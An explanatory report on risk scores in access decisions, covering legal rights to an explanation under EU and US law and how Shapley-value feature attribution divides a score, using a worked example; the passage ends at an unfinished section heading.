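# Explaining Opaque Risk Scores in Access Decisions: What Can Be Demanded and What Explanation Methods Deliver

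## How a risk score comes to decide who gets access

Access control is the part of security that determines who may use a system, account, service or place, and what they may do there. For decades it relied on lists and rules that people wrote. Many organisations now also use a risk score, a number that a model computes from data about a person or request, and compare it with a threshold before granting access. An access decision is any decision to grant, limit, delay or refuse a person's access, and the affected person is the one it concerns. People who are refused tend to ask why. When the decision uses a learned score, whose formula comes from training on past data, the organisation may be unable or unwilling to answer.

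The arrangement is also common outside computing departments. Employers score requests for privileged sessions, in which an employee holds administrator rights over a server or a database. Payment companies score transactions, and platforms score accounts. Lenders score applicants for credit, some welfare agencies score benefit claims, and border authorities screen travellers before departure. The consequences range from a blocked card payment, which is often a nuisance, to a stopped benefit, which can mean unpaid rent.

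The newest setting is vetted access to powerful AI models. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in code looks the same whether the person means to patch them or exploit them, so the company considers who is asking. In June 2026, OpenAI restricted a new model to customers whom the US administration had approved, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, has tiers, and the company names factors it considers, including identity checks and intended use, but gives no weights or threshold. Anthropic runs a similar scheme with three tiers. It is unclear whether any of these approvals use a score, and some may rest on human judgment alone, but either way a rejected applicant is missing the same reasons.

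### Rules that somebody wrote

The simplest written policy is an access control list, which names the people who may use each file or machine. Lists get unwieldy as staff and files multiply, so organisations moved to roles, which bundle permissions by job, and then to rules based on attributes. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a hospital rule that lets all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view the medical records of heart patients. The system refuses a nurse from another department because she doesn't meet that rule. She can challenge the actual basis for the refusal by asking whether the hospital has recorded her department correctly or by arguing that the rule is too narrow.

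Nobi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning in Access Control*, note that written policies can accumulate so many roles that people get access they shouldn't have, and that attribute rules take skilled people a lot of work to design. These problems are a large part of why researchers began to train models on access records. In some systems, the model replaces the written policy altogether, so there is no written rule to cite as the reason for a decision. One widely used set of records comes from Amazon, where staff decided employees' requests by hand over two years and granted more than 90 per cent of them. A model trained on these records learns what staff allowed, which may not be what the company wanted, and the high share of approvals biases it towards granting access.

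Nobi and colleagues describe a trade-off in which performance rises and understanding falls as access control moves from written policy to decision trees to neural networks. The evidence that performance rises is patchy. They cite a 2019 comparison in which Luca Cappelletti's team tested four learning methods on access logs. On the Amazon data, all four got only about half the decisions right, though the neural network did somewhat better than the others. On a more balanced log, all four did very well, including the readable ones.

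Commercial products more often put the score inside a written policy. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two designs. A criteria-based system grants access only if the request meets every condition on a list. A score-based system computes a confidence level from weighted inputs and grants access if that level exceeds the resource's threshold. With a risk score, by contrast, a high number counts against the request. A system that combines the two designs can look more informative than it is. *Fraud prevention rules*, from the payment company Stripe, includes a now-deprecated rule that blocked any payment with a risk level of "highest". The rule is written down, but its only condition is that the model produced a high score. To find the reasons for the score, a merchant has to look in a separate section of the payment page, where Stripe gives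 more detail, according to its *Transaction risk prevention*.

### From signals to a decision

The process starts with signals, which are raw observations such as the network address, browser, time of day and number of files opened. According to Microsoft's *Risk-based access policies*, the company's Entra ID Protection service analyses hundreds of signals during each sign-in to a work account.

The system turns signals into features, the inputs that the model uses, such as whether the device is new. This step already involves judgment, because a device is new only in comparison with some stored history. Microsoft, for example, switches off its check for unfamiliar sign-in properties for at least a new user's first five days, while the algorithm learns that user's habits. The same laptop can therefore count against one colleague and not another.

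The model then combines the features into a score. Stripe's *Fraud scores explained* presents this as an advantage because staff get a single indicator in place of dozens of data points. But staff can't see the reasons behind the score unless the supplier reports them separately. Stripe's score runs from 0 to 99. Microsoft instead reports a risk level of low, medium or high, according to how confident it is that an outsider knows the user's credentials.

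The organisation or its supplier sets the threshold by deciding how much risk to accept. By default, Stripe treats a score of 65 or more as elevated risk and 75 or more as high risk, and blocks the high-risk payments. Stripe's *Radar risk settings* also describes a scheme in which a business picks a goal, such as maximising protection or revenue, and Stripe adjusts the block threshold automatically. A customer with the same score could then pass at one shop and fail at another, and an explanation of the score alone would not account for the difference.

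A risk score can lead to several outcomes besides refusal. A low score usually means entry. In the middle range, the system may require an extra check, such as a second proof of identity, or pass the case to a human. Stripe, for example, lets merchants on some plans queue elevated-risk payments for manual review. NIST also describes partial access, where a user may read a file but not change it. Microsoft supplies ready-made policies that block high-risk users and, in a preview version, high-risk AI agents. A user who passes Microsoft's extra check clears the risk on that sign-in and can keep working, even if nobody explains what raised the risk.

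The score can also change. Microsoft runs a fast model with limited information during the sign-in and a second model afterwards, which can close a risk that the first one raised. Stripe alters the reported score on a small subset of payments to measure how well its models perform, so the score on the screen may not be the one the model produced. Anyone who later asks why a request failed needs the inputs, score and threshold that applied when it failed.

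### The engineer's request

An invented example makes the later arguments easier to follow. An engineer asks for administrator access to a database. The system looks at three features: whether her device is new (N), whether the hour is unusual for her (H), and whether the data volume is high (V). Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The model computes

score = 10 + 20N + 10H + 15V + 30NH

and the system refuses any request that scores 60 or more. The last term is an interaction. It adds 30 points only when a new device and an unusual hour coincide, on top of what each adds separately. The engineer's request has all three features, so her score is 10 + 20 + 10 + 15 + 30 = 85, and the system refuses her.

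| New device (N) | Unusual hour (H) | High data volume (V) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Grant |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 | Grant |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 25 | Grant |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | Grant |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 35 | Grant |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 45 | Grant |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 70 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 85 | Refuse |

The numbers in the example are made up, but the inputs are ordinary. NIST describes an accountant who tries to reach the financial system in the middle of the night from an unrecognisable location, and a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. *Unified risk signals in Microsoft Entra ID Protection* (2026) describes an interaction like the one in the example, in which a feature evaluates related detections together, so a user whose separate signals amounted to medium risk may be rated high risk.

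### Complexity and secrecy

The engineer's formula fits on one line, so if she cannot find out why the system refused her, it is because her employer or the software supplier has not shown her the formula. This is opacity from secrecy. Opacity from complexity occurs when people can inspect a model but still cannot understand why it gave a particular result. A neural network with millions of parameters may be opaque in this way even to the people who helped train it. Either condition is enough to make a model opaque, and many commercial models meet both.

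Complexity and secrecy need different remedies. Explanation methods address complexity, but they do not help a person if the organisation refuses to show them the output. A duty to disclose addresses that secrecy, though the disclosed file may be too complex for anyone to understand.

Microsoft "doesn't provide specific details about how risk is calculated" for sign-ins, according to a company statement that a forum moderator quoted in *AZ 500* in reply to a question from Benjamin (2021). *Entra ID High Risk Sign-in*, an alert rule from the security-software firm Elastic, carries much the same statement. Elastic gives the alert its own risk score of 73, so its score rests on another whose derivation Microsoft keeps secret. Customers who pay for Microsoft's premium licence can see which detection fired. For many of the same detections, other customers see only the label "Additional risk detected",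 which leaves an employer knowing little more than the employee.

Applicants for vetted AI access can be refused with a similar lack of explanation. If verification fails permanently, OpenAI support staff cannot override the result or "provide details about the checks behind the result". There may be sound security reasons for this, but it harms applicants when the system is at fault. After correcting a technical problem in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak users, apologised for its error, and told them to apply again with no guarantee of approval. Without the email OpenAI sent them about this, those users could not have told the company's mistake from a finding about themselves.

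### One decision or the whole model

An explanation can cover a single decision or the whole model. From an explanation of her decision, the engineer would learn that she scored 85 against a threshold of 60, with all three features present, and perhaps how much each contributed. An explanation of the model would give her the formula, which she could use to work out all eight rows of the table. She couldn't infer the formula from the explanation of her decision, since many formulas produce 85 for the same inputs. Even the formula wouldn't show why the interaction weighs 30, or what the system counts as an unusual hour for somebody who works shifts.

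Both kinds of explanation are approximations when the model is complex. Nobi and colleagues describe one of each for a neural network that decides access. One ranks the inputs by their influence on a particular decision, and the other turns the network into a decision tree that people can read as rules. The researchers concede that this does not guarantee a fully accurate understanding.

### Who wants the explanation

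*A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (Rjoub, Bentahar and colleagues, 2023) lists purposes for explanation that include justifying a decision, finding errors, satisfying regulators and checking fairness. Different people need explanations for different purposes, and an explanation that helps one person can be useless to another.

The engineer wants to get into the database. If she can't, she wants to know that night, in ordinary words, whether the refusal rests on a mistake and what she could do about it. General grounds are little help with this. For example, Anthropic tells users who ask why it banned their account after verification that the cause may be repeated violations of its usage policy, an unsupported location, a breach of its terms or use by someone under 18. It offers an appeal form, but an appeal is hard to write with only that list to go on.

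The reviewer is the colleague who looks at a blocked user's case and can let her in. Reviewers have a queue of cases, and need evidence that separates a thief with her password from an engineer working late on a new laptop. Knowing how often an alert is wrong can help them as much as knowing the reasons for it. Microsoft warns that its detection for anomalous sign-in tokens is more likely than usual to raise false alarms at low and medium risk, so a reviewer who knows this can give such an alert less weight. Nobi and colleagues point out that granting an unauthorised request can do more harm than denying a legitimate one. Refusal is therefore the safer choice for a reviewer when the explanation is vague.

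An auditor is anyone whose job is to check the system from outside the team that runs it, whether internal audit, a regulator, a court's expert or a researcher. The auditor is less interested in this engineer's request than in the thousands around it, and asks whether night-shift staff are refused more often than their conduct warrants, or whether the threshold changed in March. NIST expects an initial "tuning" phase in which misconfigured systems deny requests they should approve, and an auditor would want to know which refusals date from it. The auditor also has to test the explanations for faithfulness, which is how far an explanation matches what the model did, and the engineer cannot test that from her one refusal.

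A court asks whether the organisation had lawful grounds for refusing this person. The orders it can make depend on legal thresholds that differ by country and sector, but any court will want reasons that the other side can test, through an expert if necessary. The organisation therefore needs a record from the time of the refusal and a way to show that the reasons it gives are the ones that led to the refusal. An explanation that it writes months later, from a model it has since retrained, is weak evidence of why it refused the person.

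## What the law lets an affected person demand

The most general right to an explanation comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations use personal data. It places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Under Article 15, anyone can ask a controller for a copy of the data it is using about them. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles people who face automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences the controller expects for them.

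Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The right does not apply if the controller needs the decision to make or carry out a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A controller that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision.

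Lawyers disagreed for years about whether these articles create a right to an explanation. The right to "an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, in the regulation's preamble. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) describes the dispute. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that Article 15 required only general information about how a system works, which a controller could give before it made any decision. Other scholars replied that people cannot contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it. The EU's highest court agreed with the critics in a 2025 case about a credit score.

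### When the score is itself the decision

In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to settle who makes the decision when one company computes a score and another acts on it. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but said the inputs and their weights were a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

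If SCHUFA was right, it had no duty to tell OQ how it had calculated her score, and the lender, which might have had that duty, generally would not know. The court closed this gap by ruling that an agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if a third party "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to contract with someone. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

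The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. An agency whose scores count as decisions is therefore breaking the law unless an exception applies. The court left the German judges to decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

A similar gap arises in security when an employer relies on a score whose calculation the supplier does not disclose, as Microsoft's customers do. SCHUFA offers an argument for asking the supplier for an explanation, but it may be of limited use. The ruling was about credit agencies, which decide for themselves how to use the data they hold. A security supplier may instead be a processor under the GDPR, computing scores on the employer's behalf, in which case the employer has to answer the request. Article 22 also applies only if the refusal of access is serious enough, and many security refusals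 are not.

### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading case on what an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a 10-euro-a-month contract with a customer, CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more.

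The company lost in October 2019. The Austrian court found that CK could not tell from the information she had received how the company had arrived at her score. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The judgment became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already done enough, so CK got nothing further. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give her.

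According to the expert, CK should receive the personal data that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value the company assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company should also give her a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

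The Vienna court had a particular reason to want a check. The information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK, including a score, showed that she had very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. Whatever caused the mismatch, an explanation of the good score could not explain the refusal.

The Court of Justice ruled that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced in her case. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise, easily understood form. She must be able to tell which of her data the company used. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. If the profiling behind the refusal differed from the profiling that produced the good score, the company must also explain the difference.

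The words "actually applied" make faithfulness part of the legal duty. An account of some other calculation does not meet that duty, however clear and plausible it is.

The court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that a company does not meet its duty merely by sending a complex mathematical formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that it could be enough, for example, to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. The engineer's employer could tell her that the score was based on the device, the hour and the data volume, and that the same request from a known device would have scored 35 and gone through, which would probably be more useful to her than the formula.

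The explanation would be less useful to someone who doubted it. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to check for herself whether the decision was really based on it. The Court of Justice did not give her a way to do this. It pointed to her general right of access, which lets her check that her personal data are correct but not how the model used them. She is entitled to a true explanation, but she may need a regulator or a judge to find out whether she has received one.

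Austrian law generally excluded access wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret, but the court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that particular case and decides how much the person may see, so the company may still be allowed to withhold its formula.

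### Drivers locked out of their accounts

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three rulings in cases closer to security. A group of London drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, with help from a union, had asked how the companies' systems matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. Metikoš reports that the court granted most of their requests.

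One of the cases concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's summary, *Uber judgment*, the messages to three of them gave no specific details of the alleged fraud, and Uber told all four that the decision was final. Uber maintained that people had made these decisions. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, on the earlier hearing in the case, describes a rule that two employees of Uber's risk team had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver.

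According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the appeal judges were not convinced that this review was real. Uber said that staff in Kraków investigated each case by hand after a signal of possible fraud, but it did not show that this was much more than a symbolic act. The court also could not find an example of the team speaking to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. European regulators' guidance, as Metikoš summarises it, requires the human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, which two signatures do not prove.

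According to Metikoš, the court ordered disclosure of the factors behind a decision and their weights "at an aggregated level", with enough information for the driver to understand the reasons. For example, a company could state that the fraud decision rested mostly on cancelled trips and partly on unusual routes, without necessarily revealing the exact formula. Uber and Ola objected that this would reveal trade secrets. The court replied that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, since they could provide part of the information.

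The request in the Ola case covered the driver's "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The companies argued that disclosing information about fraud allegations would undermine their security, but the court rejected this, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*. Using a fraud score for security therefore does not by itself exempt a company from explaining it, although a better-supported objection might succeed.

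The drivers did not get their explanations straight away after winning. By October 2023, the court had ordered Uber to pay them 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day of non-compliance, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

Metikoš welcomes the rulings but criticises their scope. The court held that Article 15(1)(h) covers only decisions made solely by automated means. The Austrian data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020, when it granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated. Under the court's reading, if Uber had shown that its reviewers did meaningful work, the drivers would have lost their right to an explanation of the fraud signals those reviewers relied on. The Court of Justice framed its answer in CK's case around automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22, which gives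 the broader view little support.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over its deactivation of drivers, citing breaches of Article 22 and of the duty to inform people about profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The investigation covered 2018 to 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and could deactivate them permanently if their ratings stayed low. A French human rights association had filed the complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority. Uber has appealed, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator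 fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

### Which security refusals are serious enough

Article 22 does not define a decision that "similarly significantly affects" someone. Recital 71 gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human involvement. CK's case suggests that the sum at stake can be small. But it is not strong evidence, because the Austrian courts had already ruled in her favour and the Court of Justice did not have to decide whether a 10-euro phone contract was significant enough.

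A lost job is clearly serious enough, since dismissal ends a contract. It is harder to show that the software made the decision, because a security score will usually start an investigation and a manager will decide what to do about the findings. The employee then has to argue that the manager's role was symbolic, like that of Uber's reviewers, or that the manager drew so strongly on the score that the score was the decision. A court might not accept the second argument, which extends SCHUFA from banks' use of credit scores to employers' use of security scores.

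Whether losing an account counts depends largely on what the person used it for. A driver who loses a work account loses income, and a trader who sells through one platform is in a similar position, unlike someone who loses a spare email address. A temporary block may also count if it stops someone from earning, since the Dutch authority's case against Uber included automatic suspensions as well as permanent deactivations. The same reasoning could help a security researcher who needs vetted access to an AI model for paid work, though it would be harder to show that refusing new access does as much damage as taking away an existing account.

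A blocked session is the weakest case. The engineer still has her job and her pay, a colleague may be able to run the query for her, and she might get in the next morning. A request for a second proof of identity affects her even less. Her case would be stronger if the system blocked her every week and she lost shifts, or if the blocks counted against her at her annual review. One refusal is unlikely to be enough, so it would help her to keep a record of the consequences.

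This leaves many security decisions outside the right to an explanation. Software often refuses a session without human involvement, but the effect is usually minor, while a decision with a major effect, such as a dismissal, usually involves a human.

The engineer can still use the ordinary right of access, which does not depend on how serious the refusal was. The Court of Justice treated the credit profile that Dun & Bradstreet had generated about CK as something she could obtain under this right. By the same reasoning, the engineer could ask for her score of 85 and the recorded values of the three features. If the log records her device as new when she has used it for a year, she can spot the mistake without an explanation of the model. Her employer may object that disclosure would harm security or other people's rights, but would have to justify the objection.

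### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions in which a human takes part, which is the gap that Metikoš complained of. It applies when a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system) bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*).

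The subjects listed in Annex III include recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement, education and border control, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026). The annex also covers eligibility for public benefits, and systems that employers use to monitor workers' behaviour or to decide on dismissal. The entry on credit scoring leaves out systems that detect financial fraud, so it doesn't help a customer whose payment is blocked by a fraud score. Nothing in the annex covers the engineer's access score as such, though it might come under employment if her employer used it to assess her conduct. Article 86 also excludes systems that manage critical infrastructure, even though the annex lists them.

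People can apparently use this right, set out in Article 86 of the AI Act, from 2 August 2026, though the date is harder to work out than it should be. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from that day. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, but only the rules in Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the regulation does not amend it. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a consolidated version of the article on dates, still gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and the law firm Steptoe confirms that obligations keep their old dates unless the regulation specifically changes them.

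Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the classification it depends on was postponed. That classification comes from Article 6, in Section 1 of Chapter III, which makes the systems listed in Annex III high-risk. Until December 2027, a deployer can argue that no listed system is legally high-risk yet, so nobody can claim the right under Article 86. The affected person can reply that Article 86 identifies the systems by reference to Annex III, which already exists. The deployer has the better argument, because Article 86 requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed.

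The amended Article 111(2) also strengthens the deployer's position. If a high-risk system was in service before the date on which Chapter III applies, the Act covers its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. On the natural reading, the date for an Annex III system is 2 December 2027, so every scoring system in use today was in service before it. A deployer could turn down an Article 86 request now and another in 2028 if the design has not changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* also lists.

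Organisations retrain many risk scores regularly, and Article 111 does not specify when retraining becomes a significant change of design, so this is likely to be disputed. Someone who wants reasons for a refusal today should use the GDPR if the decision was fully automated. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

### Platform workers, and a plan to amend the GDPR

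Drivers and couriers have a stronger claim under the Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law. Under Article 11, they can demand an explanation of any decision an automated system made or supported, so a platform cannot avoid explaining a decision by adding a human reviewer. The platform must also name a contact person to discuss the facts and reasons with the worker.

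The rules are stricter when a platform restricts, suspends or terminates an account. The platform must give the worker written reasons, without being asked, by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to give a precise written reply. Under Article 10, a human must make the decision to suspend or terminate an account. The Uber drivers who received a message with no details would have had a much simpler case under these rules. But a directive generally binds private companies only through national legislation, so a driver in a country that missed the deadline for passing that legislation may have to rely on the GDPR instead.

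The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing Article 22's right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with a list of conditions under which controllers may make them. The proposal would also let controllers rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early draft from the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council's presidency circulated a revised text, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), in May, and the Council announced its agreed position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October.

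EDRi's assessment is only weak evidence of what the governments agreed to in October, because the text was revised further. The Council's position is a mandate to negotiate with the European Parliament, so for an affected person, Articles 15 and 22 remain as they are until the two institutions adopt an amendment.

### Credit refusals and other decisions in the United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to these European rights, and its strongest right to reasons is in credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives applicants refused by a lender the right to a statement of specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. A refusal notice must either include the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender cannot merely reply that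 the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must be factors that the scoring system actually scored, and the lender cannot leave out a principal reason because it would puzzle the applicant. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily, the lender has to disclose it. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. CK had to go to court, but she is entitled to a fuller explanation than this.

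The commentary also allows several ways of choosing the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average of all applicants. The two comparisons can produce different principal reasons for the same refusal, and an applicant who gets one set has no way of knowing that the other was available.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it explained that a lender cannot use an algorithm too complex for the lender to give specific reasons. In 2023 it warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form if that was not the actual reason. Such circulars are less dependable now, because the bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the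 Act and Regulation B, which contain no exception for complex models, so a refused applicant can demand those reasons even if a circular is withdrawn.

Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a company refuses someone because of a report from a credit or background-check agency. The company must name the agency and tell the person that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. SCHUFA did nearly the opposite by making the agency answerable. In credit cases, the lender must give the reasons. In many other cases, the person can get the report and correct it but has no federal right to be told how the company used it. Neither Act would ordinarily help the engineer, who was not applying for credit and whose employer used its own records.

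California comes closer to the European approach. In September 2025, the state approved its privacy agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions, including those about lending, housing, education, healthcare and employment, must comply by 1 January 2027. A person can ask what the business used the technology for, how the technology processed their information to produce an output, and what the outcome was for them. The business must also notify people before it uses the technology on them and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

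The California rules apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they do not cover a decision that a human genuinely reviews, much as under the GDPR. Suspension and dismissal count as employment decisions, but a refused login is unlikely to. Businesses can withhold trade secrets and some security information from their answers.

### Who can demand what

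| Who | What they can demand | From whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone whose personal data an organisation uses (GDPR, Article 15) | A copy of the data, which can include a score generated about them | The controller | Now; the controller normally has one month to reply |
| Someone subject to a fully automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect (GDPR, Article 15(1)(h)) | An explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data | The controller, which may be the agency that produced the score | Now; the controller normally has one month to reply |
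| The same person, if the controller relies on a contract or consent (GDPR, Article 22) | Human intervention, a chance to give their side, and a way to contest the decision | The controller | Now |
| Someone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system in Annex III (AI Act, Article 86) | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | The deployer | Formally since 2 August 2026; probably of little use before 2 December 2027, and after that mainly for new or redesigned systems |
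| A platform worker (Platform Work Directive) | An explanation of automated or machine-supported decisions; written reasons for losing an account; a review | The platform | Once national law is in place, which was due by 2 December 2026; reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and a reply to a review request within two weeks |
| A refused credit applicant in the United States (Equal Credit Opportunity Act) | The specific principal reasons | The lender | Now; normally within 30 days of a completed application, or on request after the notice |
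| A Californian subject to a significant automated decision (state privacy regulations) | The purpose, the logic and the outcome for them | The business | From 1 January 2027 |

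## Feature attribution: how it divides a score and where it misleads

The Amsterdam court wanted Uber and Ola to disclose the factors behind a decision and how much each one weighed. With an opaque model, the usual way to produce such a list is feature attribution, which gives each feature a share of the score. The engineer might read that her new device added 35 points, the unusual hour 25 and the high data volume 15. Software can produce this breakdown for almost any model, but there are several reasonable ways to divide a score, and they don't all give the same result.

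### Sharing out 75 points

The engineer's request scored 85, and a request with none of the three features scores 10, so feature attribution has to divide the 75-point difference among the features. Data volume always adds 15 points, so its share is 15. The interaction between the device and the hour adds another 30, but the formula doesn't determine how to divide those points between the two.

The best-known answer comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. Here the features are the players. The calculation starts from a baseline request with all three features at zero, switches them to the engineer's values one at a time, and measures how much the score rises at each step. Each feature's share is its average rise across every possible order.

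Three features have six orders. The new device adds 20 points in the three orders where it comes before the unusual hour, and 50 in the three where it comes after, because it then triggers the interaction. Its Shapley value is therefore 35. The unusual hour adds either 10 or 40, which averages 25, and the data volume always adds 15. The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

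F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the score when the features in S have the person's values and the rest stay at the baseline. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the new device, the sum has four terms:

| Already switched on (S) | Weight | Rise when the new device joins |
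|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Unusual hour | 1/6 | 70 − 20 = 50 |
| High data volume | 1/6 | 45 − 25 = 20 |
| Both | 1/3 | 85 − 35 = 50 |

The weighted total is again 35.

Much of the method's authority comes from a uniqueness theorem that *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted from game theory. The paper showed that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of shares, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. Local accuracy means that the shares add up to the gap between the baseline and the actual score. Missingness means that an absent feature gets no share. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share does not fall.

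A cruder method is to remove each feature separately from the full request and measure how far the score drops. This gives 50 for the device, 40 for the hour and 15 for the volume. The total is 105 because the method counts the interaction twice, so it fails local accuracy. But the engineer can use these drops to work out what her score would have been without each feature, which she can't do with Shapley values.

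### Compared with whom?

The uniqueness theorem determines how to divide the points once somebody has chosen v, which includes deciding how to represent an absent feature. Suppose the engineer works nights and her employer compares her request with a routine night-shift one, where the unusual-hour feature is already 1. That baseline scores 20, leaving 65 points to explain. The device now gets 50, the volume 15 and the hour 0, although the hour was the second-biggest reason for her score under the earlier baseline. Both lists are correct Shapley values for the same request and model.

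More often, the baseline is a population. For a model that only adds up its features, a feature's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the population average (*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, 2026). This rule applies to data volume, which is not part of the interaction. If one request in five has a high data volume, the engineer's share for volume is 15 × (1 − 0.2) = 12. If her employer compares her only with data analysts, and four-fifths of their requests have a high volume, her share falls to 15 × (1 − 0.8) = 3. An organisation can therefore reduce the share of an awkward reason by choosing a population in which the feature is common. US lenders have a similar freedom when they choose which applicants to compare a refused applicant with.

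Even the sign of a feature's share can depend on the population the person is compared with. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives a model that computes x₁ − x₂², where a higher result is better, and a person whose x₂ is 4. If the population's values of x₂ are spread evenly between 2 and 5, the average of x₂² is 13 and the person's share for this feature is 13 − 16 = −3. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the share is +12. In both cases, raising x₂ would make the person's result worse, so someone who took the positive share as a reason to raise it would hurt their own case.

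### A bill that the engineer can't subtract from

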